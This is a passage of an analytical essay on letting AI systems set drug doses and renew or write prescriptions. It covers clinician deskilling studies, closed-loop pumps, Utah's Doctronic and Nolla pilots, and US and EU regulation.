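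The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after (confidence interval for the fall 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But the study wasn't randomised, so something else that changed over those months may have caused the fall. Advanced adenomas matter more, and the number found per patient hardly changed.

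In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using an AI, while using it and after they stopped. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference disappeared after adjustment. The study could have missed a decline in finding smaller growths, and some of the inexperienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase.

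Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish situation is more relevant to dosing, because a nurse who takes over from a failed pump will usually have been relying on pumps all week.

AI may also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but the study included only six doctors.

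These colonoscopy results apply only roughly to dosing. Spotting polyps depends on visual attention, which may recover quickly, while titration depends on predicting how a patient will respond. A polyp detector also leaves the doctor to do the rest of the procedure, but a closed loop takes over titration completely, so clinicians could lose more skill. However, nurses who forget a written insulin protocol can look it up. Studies of clinicians' skill in dosing insulin, anaesthetics and anticoagulants would be better evidence than colonoscopy studies.

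### Why lost skill matters most at level 3

At level 1, a doctor can keep her dosing skills in practice by choosing a dose before she sees the AI's. Kempt and Nagel similarly expect physicians to keep their diagnostic skills if they still make the first diagnosis.

Level 3 removes this practice but still relies on the skill. A nurse who changes noradrenaline by hand four times an hour makes 144 changes in three 12-hour shifts. If a pump takes over and alerts her once a fortnight, she makes very few, and only for patients whose blood pressure the pump couldn't control. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial control rooms, where automation left people the hardest tasks and took away the practice they needed for them.

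Loss of skill can reinforce itself. An AI should call a clinician only if she is likely to do better than it would. As her skill declines, it should therefore call her less often, which gives her even less practice. Nurses who learned to titrate by hand may mask the problem for years, until they retire and are replaced by nurses who have never done it.

Hospitals could schedule shifts without the pump, but patients on those shifts would probably have their blood pressure in range less of the time, for the benefit of future patients. Simulation avoids this. A hospital could test whether staff can take over a simulated patient in the time they would have with the real pump, and use a lower level of autonomy if they can't.

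### Sedasys: whose interest was at stake?

Doctors who defend their role may be protecting patients, their own income, or both. Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine, shows how hard these motives can be to separate. It gave the sedative propofol to healthy adults during colonoscopy and similar examinations, and reduced or stopped the drug if it detected signs of too much sedation. The medical team stayed in the room, so it was roughly a level 2 system. The American regulator rejected it in 2010, then approved it in 2013 on condition that an anaesthesia professional was immediately available. The company withdrew it in 2016, citing poor sales.

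The American Society of Anesthesiologists had opposed the machine. Its members were paid to sedate such patients, so they had an obvious interest in keeping the work. But propofol can stop a patient's breathing, the margin between sedation and general anaesthesia is narrow, and no drug reverses propofol's effects. Unlike an objection about lost work, this safety objection would be just as strong if anaesthetists had fixed salaries.

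Patients also had reason to want Sedasys. In a trial of 1,000 patients, those on Sedasys had less severe drops in blood oxygen than those given the usual sedatives without an anaesthetist. The trial didn't compare the machine with an anaesthetist giving propofol, so it couldn't show that anaesthetists were unnecessary. The manufacturer also wanted to sell the machine, and clinics could save money by using it.

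Sedasys could provide only light to moderate sedation, while many American doctors and patients were used to deeper sedation. Its withdrawal therefore doesn't show that it was unsafe or that anaesthetists forced it off the market. On Funer and Wiesing's view of discretion, the anaesthetists' loss of control would have mattered only if it left patients worse off.

### Where the saved time goes

Supporters of medical AI hope it will give clinicians more time with patients. Funer and Wiesing share the hope, but think hospitals and governments will have to act to stop the saved time from going to extra or more profitable work.

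Suppose an intensive care nurse has two patients and spends 30 minutes of each hour on each, including 10 minutes adjusting pumps. If closed loops take over the pumps, each patient could get 30 minutes of other care instead of 20. If the hospital then gives her a third patient, each gets 20 minutes again, and a fourth would reduce that to 15. That may still be a good use of the time, because the third patient might otherwise have had no bed. But the hospital can't then claim that automating the pumps has given each patient more of the nurse's attention.

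Hirmiz (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, argues that clinicians owe patients compassion, recognition, communication, trust and respect for their choices, and that AI has only a limited capacity to provide these. Adjusting a pump also brings a nurse to the bedside, where she may notice that the patient is frightened or in pain. If AI adjusts the pump instead, the hospital has to give her another reason to visit.

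Insulin clinics may have more to gain, because if an app handles the weekly dose changes, a nurse can spend an appointment asking why the patient keeps missing injections. Some patients will still want a person to take responsibility for the dose. In *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, several patients said they would forgive a doctor's error more readily than an AI's, and one said that only another human could give a real second opinion.

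## Who may allow an AI to prescribe without a clinician, and on what grounds?

The best argument for letting AI prescribe without a clinician is that some patients have no doctor to advise them on their dose, but nobody has yet produced good evidence that AI can do this safely. In the United States, the states decide who may prescribe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell, so a prescribing AI may need permission from both. Utah has gone furthest, though its first programme only lets an AI repeat doses that a clinician chose.

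### Utah's renewal pilot

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of AI Policy that can suspend particular rules while a company tests a product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry also has to join the agreement. For prescriptions, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

The renewal pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient consents, proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The software checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health. It then either sends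 a pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. The pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and excludes controlled substances. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that each renewal costs $4 and that the company has malpractice insurance for the AI.

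Under the agreement, the division also won't discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised, provided the clinician had no direct contact with the patient. A prescription could therefore carry the name of someone who has never looked at it, although an injured patient can still sue. Utah excused the AI from a telehealth rule on keeping medical records and making them available to patients. Doctronic has to log each decision, but the patient's next doctor may not learn why the AI renewed a drug.

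Physicians' review shrinks in stages. A later pilot with another company, Nolla Health, follows the same pattern for acne drugs.

| Physician's review | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions | Closest level on Festor's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients | 1 |
| Afterwards, for every patient | Next 1,000 | Next 400 | 3 |
| Monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% | 3 |

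The biggest change comes after the first stage. A physician who reviews a prescription a week later may spot a mistake, but the patient may already have taken seven doses.

Press accounts of the stages differ from the signed agreement. The agreement counts patients, but Becker's Hospital Review reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The agreement requires a check of every decision in the second stage, whereas Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that physicians would check only 10% of cases. The agreement also lists the measures to assess before moving to the next stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

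### The board's objection and the first results

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and that patients who keep renewing a drug without being assessed may stay on a poor treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a physician still approved every renewal and that the board's role is advisory. The physician's approval was a good reason not to stop the pilot immediately, but it didn't answer the board's objection to the later stages, when no physician would approve a renewal before the patient received it.

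In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Of 1,000 requests, that would give:

- 655 renewals that the reviewing physician also approved
- 65 renewals for which the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result
- 193 escalations that the physician considered appropriate
- 87 escalations that the physician considered overcautious

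A second physician then looked at the disputed renewals. In 97% of the cases where the AI had recommended renewal, at least one of the two physicians agreed with it. This figure is biased in the AI's favor because nobody gave a second opinion on the renewals that the first physician had approved, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. Fierce Healthcare adds that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

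In a letter to the board, the American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates don't by themselves show that the tool is safe to use independently. Two doctors can both approve a renewal that harms the patient. The later stages won't reveal much about rare harm either. If renewals seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 29% chance of seeing no such harm among the first 1,250 patients.

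The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also no robust evidence of benefit. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor was still approving every renewal in October, so the pilot had not yet tested the unsupervised prescribing it was known for. Its 12-month term was due to end late that month unless the state extended it.

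### First prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more health pilots, two of which involve prescriptions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one with August AI, whose software can renew prescriptions for stable adults but can't change a dose. The other is the Nolla pilot, in which an AI can write a first prescription. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists an earlier pilot with Legion Health.

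HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes Nolla's app, which scans the patient's face, scores the acne from clear to severe, and uses the score and the patient's medical history to pick one of eight creams or gels. Their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla consulted the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

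Utah has tested AI in two easier parts of prescribing, so success in both pilots wouldn't show that an AI can set the dose of a dangerous drug. Doctronic handles some drugs that can do serious harm, but a clinician has already chosen the dose. Nolla's software does choose the treatment, though a poor choice among its creams is unlikely to injure anyone badly.

### A renewal repeats a dose

Renewing a prescription is different from setting a dose, though much of the debate treats them as the same. Doctronic's AI can renew a prescription at the same dose, decline to renew it, or call a physician, but it can't change the dose. If the database shows a more recent prescription at a different dose, the AI has to escalate.

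Renewing a prescription still involves a judgement about the dose, because it assumes that the old dose is still right. Suppose a man takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and then loses 20 kilograms. His blood pressure may now be low enough to make him feel faint, and he may not connect this with the drug. Drug Topics (2026) notes that the AI can't measure blood pressure before it renews lisinopril, while a pharmacist can. A doctor who measured it might halve the dose. The AI can get the dose halved only if it recognises that something is wrong and escalates the case to a clinician.

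The state has tried to keep drugs that need such checks off the list. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the AI should have to see the patient's full medical record. It decided against a strict requirement, partly because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory tests. But the list in the agreement includes levothyroxine, whose dose doctors set by a blood test of thyroid function, and metformin, which can be dangerous in people with failing kidneys. Their inclusion weakens the office's main reason for not requiring the full record, since the memorandum gives thyroid tests and kidney function as examples of what that record would add.

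The office proposed tighter rules for some drugs. Patients on certain anticoagulants would need current lab results and regular visits to a physician. Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them, would come off the list. HealthDay reports that the state eventually dropped two drugs.

Gerke, Cohen and Parikh warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that Utah's AI prescription-renewal pilot could lead to programmes that cover more drugs and let AI write first prescriptions autonomously, according to an excerpt in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*. The step from renewals to first prescriptions would be largest for drugs that need an individual dose. Renewing 10,000 levothyroxine prescriptions would show, at best, that an AI can identify when a dose should stay the same, not that it can choose between 75 and 100 micrograms for somebody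 whose blood test has changed.

Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that he hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe. Doctors usually start the newer weight-loss injections at a low dose and raise it in steps, so a renewal that accurately repeats the old dose may not be what the patient needs.

### The case for permission

Supporters argue that critics compare AI with a careful doctor whom many patients don't have. According to the memorandum, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that when Utah announced its October pilots, an executive at Intermountain Health said up to 40% of today's providers would have retired by 2035. Somebody who runs out of a blood-pressure drug and waits six weeks for an appointment may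 have a stroke. Refusing to let AI prescribe therefore also harms patients, although nobody will trace such a stroke to a regulator's decision.

The people who make this argument often stand to gain from it. Doctronic charges for each renewal and sells video visits with doctors. Nolla's patients pay about $5 a month for the app and about $50 for custom-mixed medicines, so if Nolla earns money on the medicines, it gains whenever its software prescribes one. Health systems such as Intermountain could save on staff. Doctors have the opposite interest, and all 11 people who signed the licensing board's letter hold the kind of licence that the AI would not need. These interests are a good reason to want evidence from somebody with no stake in the result, though they don't show that either side is wrong.

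The statistic they favour is somewhat doubtful. Pavelle says that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting the prescription. The memorandum says only that researchers have associated about that many deaths with failure to take medicines as prescribed. The link may not be causal, because people who are very ill or poor may be more likely both to miss doses and to die. Pavelle's 30% also includes people who can't afford the drug, whom a quicker renewal wouldn't help. Gerke and colleagues ask whether the pilot addresses a clinically meaningful problem.

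The argument from delay is much stronger for heart failure, where the dose is often too low. Patients do best on several drugs, which doctors start at low doses and raise over weeks while checking blood pressure, kidney function and potassium. Many never reach the recommended doses because nobody has time to see them that often. STRONG-HF, a trial published in 2022, randomised 1,078 patients who had been in hospital with heart failure. Clinicians saw half of them frequently and raised them to full doses within two weeks of discharge, while the other half had usual care. Within 180 days, 15.2% of the patients whose doses were raised quickly had died or returned to hospital with heart failure, compared with 23.3% of those who had usual care.

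That trial tested titration by clinicians with frequent visits, so it doesn't show that an AI could achieve the same results. But if software could safely do even part of this titration, it might prevent far more harm than making renewals easier would.

The American government is funding ADVOCATE, a programme of its health research agency ARPA-H, to develop an AI agent that helps manage heart failure and other cardiovascular disease around the clock. The programme also plans a second AI to supervise the first, and intends to seek FDA authorisation. Pavelle cites it as a sign that governments are moving towards his position. However, the programme is a research goal rather than a finding, and the companies that build the agent would have a product to sell. The supervising AI would also need testing for mistakes it shares with the agent. Even so, ADVOCATE is more relevant to the ethics of dosing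 than Utah's pilots are, because its patients need their doses changed.

### The case against

The evidence for letting an AI prescribe without a clinician is thin. Before the Utah pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these data impressed the state and convinced the founders that the system could renew prescriptions. But urgent care mostly treats new, short-lived problems. The study didn't test whether the AI could tell when a drug that a patient had taken for years had started to cause harm.

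Oversight is also weak in places. The state relies heavily on the company's monthly reports, and an outside team found the system vulnerable to users who deliberately tried to mislead it, though the office thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. In May the office found that Doctronic's terms of service claimed the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. It proposed removing the first clause and exempting renewals from the cap. The company had been advertising its malpractice insurance since January, so the conflict with its terms might have been noticed sooner.

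Mello warns of "scope creep" in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Once people have accepted a system, its vendor may be able to change it considerably with less scrutiny than it had at the start, according to the summary of her point in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Mello also told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that most of the drugs are low risk, so she objects less to the present list than to what may follow.

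Another objection is that AI could unfairly create a lower tier of care, if people with money or good insurance see doctors and everybody else gets software. It could also make that tier permanent, because a state with a cheap app available has less reason to train doctors for rural counties. People in the lower tier would bear most of the risk of testing whether the software works.

A lower tier of care already exists without AI prescribing, and some people in it get no treatment. Banning the AI would make care more equal only if it led somebody to provide doctors. Otherwise, the ban would protect the principle of equal care but leave those who have the least worse off. A separate tier is easier to defend if it is clearly better than what its patients had before, is held to the same standard of evidence as other treatments, and gives patients a realistic way to reach a clinician.

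The current pilot may also miss many of the people it is meant to help. Patients need proof of identity, an internet connection and an earlier prescription to renew, so someone who has never seen a doctor about their blood pressure cannot use it.

### Which comparison is fair?

The Utah office compares the AI with current care. Clinics often renew drugs from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill using only the dispensing record. So strictly requiring full records would hold the AI to a standard that these clinics and pharmacists don't meet.

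This is a fair point, but the comparison with pharmacists is loose. An emergency refill in Utah is a stopgap that covers 30 days or the amount last dispensed. Doctronic's AI can renew a drug for 90 days and then renew it again. The office accepts that its comparisons are incomplete and that a full record matters most in long-term illness.

An AI renewal should be compared with what the patient would otherwise get, which differs between patients. In an invented example, 1,000 people use an AI renewal service, and 200 of them would otherwise go without their drug. Serious harm occurs in 5% of people who go without, 1% of those whose prescription is renewed by an AI and 0.5% of those whose prescription is renewed by a doctor.

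| Policy | Harmed among the 200 | Harmed among the 800 who have a doctor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| AI for everyone | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| AI only for those who would go without | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A doctor for everyone | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Offering the AI to everyone reduces total harm, but it makes the 800 worse off because they exchange a safer service for a more convenient one. Offering it only to the 200 who would otherwise go without the drug reduces harm further, but it creates the two-tier system that critics fear. The result also depends on how harmful it is to go without the drug. If doing so harmed only 1.5% of people, offering the AI to everyone would do more good than harm only if more than half of them would otherwise have had no drug.

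Nobody knows these numbers for Utah. The agreement doesn't restrict the service to people without a doctor, and the office admits it doesn't know how users differ from other patients. Asking each user how they would otherwise have got the drug would be a simple way to start finding out.

A regulator should also compare AI with other ways of solving the same problem. According to an American Medical Association article cited in Doctronic's own proposal, physicians could save two hours a day by writing prescriptions that last a year. States could also let pharmacists renew prescriptions for more drugs. Both measures would help many of the same people without AI, but they would do little for patients with heart failure, who need frequent dose changes.

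### Who has the authority in the United States?

A state licenses people to practise medicine and can punish those who practise without a licence. The FDA regulates products, so it can judge whether an insulin pump is safe enough to sell, but it doesn't decide which doctors may prescribe one.

An AI that prescribes falls under both state and federal law. Federal law requires that most prescription drugs be dispensed on the prescription of a practitioner "licensed by law". A state can promise not to enforce its own rules, but it can't waive federal ones. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. Utah's programme therefore depends partly on federal restraint, which a future administration could end. Other states may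 be less welcoming. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes approaches ranging from restrictions on what chatbots may do to supervised experiments like Utah's.

H.R. 238, a bill in Congress, would let an AI count as a prescriber under federal law if the state had authorised it to prescribe and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it as a device. This is stricter than Utah's agreement, which leaves it to Doctronic to obtain any federal permission it needs. But the bill doesn't specify which drugs the AI could prescribe, how much supervision it would need or what evidence a state should demand. David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced the bill in January 2025, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

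Under a 2016 law, the FDA doesn't regulate software that supports a clinician's decision as a device if it meets several conditions. The clinician must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and the software must not analyse medical images or continuous signals from a monitor, among other conditions. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance, saying it didn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

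The change makes it easier to sell some level 1 software without FDA review, but it doesn't cover level 3. The exemption is for software that advises professionals, and at level 3 no professional considers the advice before the patient gets the drug. Doctronic's AI might count as support for the reviewing physician in its first stage, but this is much harder to argue once renewals go straight to the pharmacy.

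The two systems can produce odd results. The FDA cleared d-Nav as a device, so once a clinician has prescribed a plan, the app is allowed to change the patient's insulin dose repeatedly. Doctronic, however, needed a special agreement with a state to renew a prescription for a blood-pressure tablet at the same dose. The law regulates who issues a prescription much more closely than who sets the dose, although a wrong dose of insulin can kill within hours.

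### European rules on autonomy

In the European Union, each country decides who may prescribe. EU medicines law defines a prescription as something issued by a qualified professional, so an AI would have no obvious legal basis for issuing its own. An AI that adjusts the dose after a doctor has prescribed the drug is treated as a medical device, and closed-loop systems that largely determine treatment are in the highest risk class.

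The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The oversight must fit the risk and the system's level of autonomy. A level 3 pump could meet this requirement if a trained person could intervene quickly enough, but it is hard to see how a level 4 pump could. The requirement has been postponed to December 2027 for high-risk systems used in listed areas and to August 2028 for medical devices, but European device law and national medical law already apply.

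The data protection rule on *solely* automated decisions covers those that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, as a harmful dose surely does. When such a decision uses health data, it generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with safeguards such as access to a human.

A clinician's signature may not be enough to exempt an AI's dosing from the EU's rule on automated decisions. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily. If doctors approve nearly every dose an AI proposes without examining it, a court could treat the AI's proposals as automated decisions too.

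### Approving a device or licensing a practitioner

Device approval and professional licensing are two models for deciding when an AI may work with less supervision. Bressman (2026) criticises Utah's approach in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*. According to TechTarget, Bressman wants common standards for licensing AI as it comes to work more like a clinician.

| | Approving a device | Licensing a practitioner |
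|---|---|---|
| What the authority judges | One product for a stated use | A person's general fitness to practise |
| Usual evidence | Tests or trials of that product | Training, examinations and supervised work |
| How autonomy increases | New evidence for a new use | Less supervision as the trainee improves |
| If something goes wrong | Reports of harm, corrections and recalls | Investigation, limits on practice or loss of the licence |

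There are good arguments for the licensing model. A junior doctor earns independence gradually, under supervisors who can hold her back, and Utah's stages roughly imitate this. A licence also gives someone continuing authority over conduct, whereas device approval focuses on the product before it reaches the market.

But examinations work for doctors partly because people who have one ability usually have certain others. Someone who can explain how kidney failure changes a drug's dose will almost certainly notice that a weight of 700 kilograms is a typing error, but an AI might pass the examination and miss the error. A faulty model could also give the same wrong dose to everyone it serves, whereas a careless doctor may harm a few of her 2,000 patients. If a board suspended an AI that renewed prescriptions for 100,000 people, they would all need another prescriber at once.

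For dosing, device approval is the better starting point because it can be specific. An authority could let a pump control noradrenaline at level 3 for adults after surgery but not for patients in septic shock. Before raising the level from 2 to 3, the authority should ask for a trial at level 3 with as many staff as a real ward would have. The trial should measure harm to patients as well as time in range, and check whether the pump alerts staff early enough. A good record at level 2 isn't a substitute, because staff may have prevented accidents that the record doesn't show.

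Licensing could add a period of supervised work with a pass mark set in advance. If the authority wanted 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of doses were harmful, it could require about 600 consecutive reviewed doses with none harmful. The doses would have to come from many different patients, since 600 adjustments to one patient's infusion would be little evidence of how safely the AI doses others. Independent clinicians should review them, and someone should add a few invented bad doses to the set to check that the reviewers are paying attention.

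The company that runs the AI would have to hold the licence, because software can't answer a complaint or change staffing. The licence could require the company to have enough clinicians to take escalated cases and to look after patients if the AI has to stop. A renewal would then cost more than $4, and some people who can't find a doctor might be unable to afford it. If a state wants AI to reach them, it may have to help pay for the clinicians.
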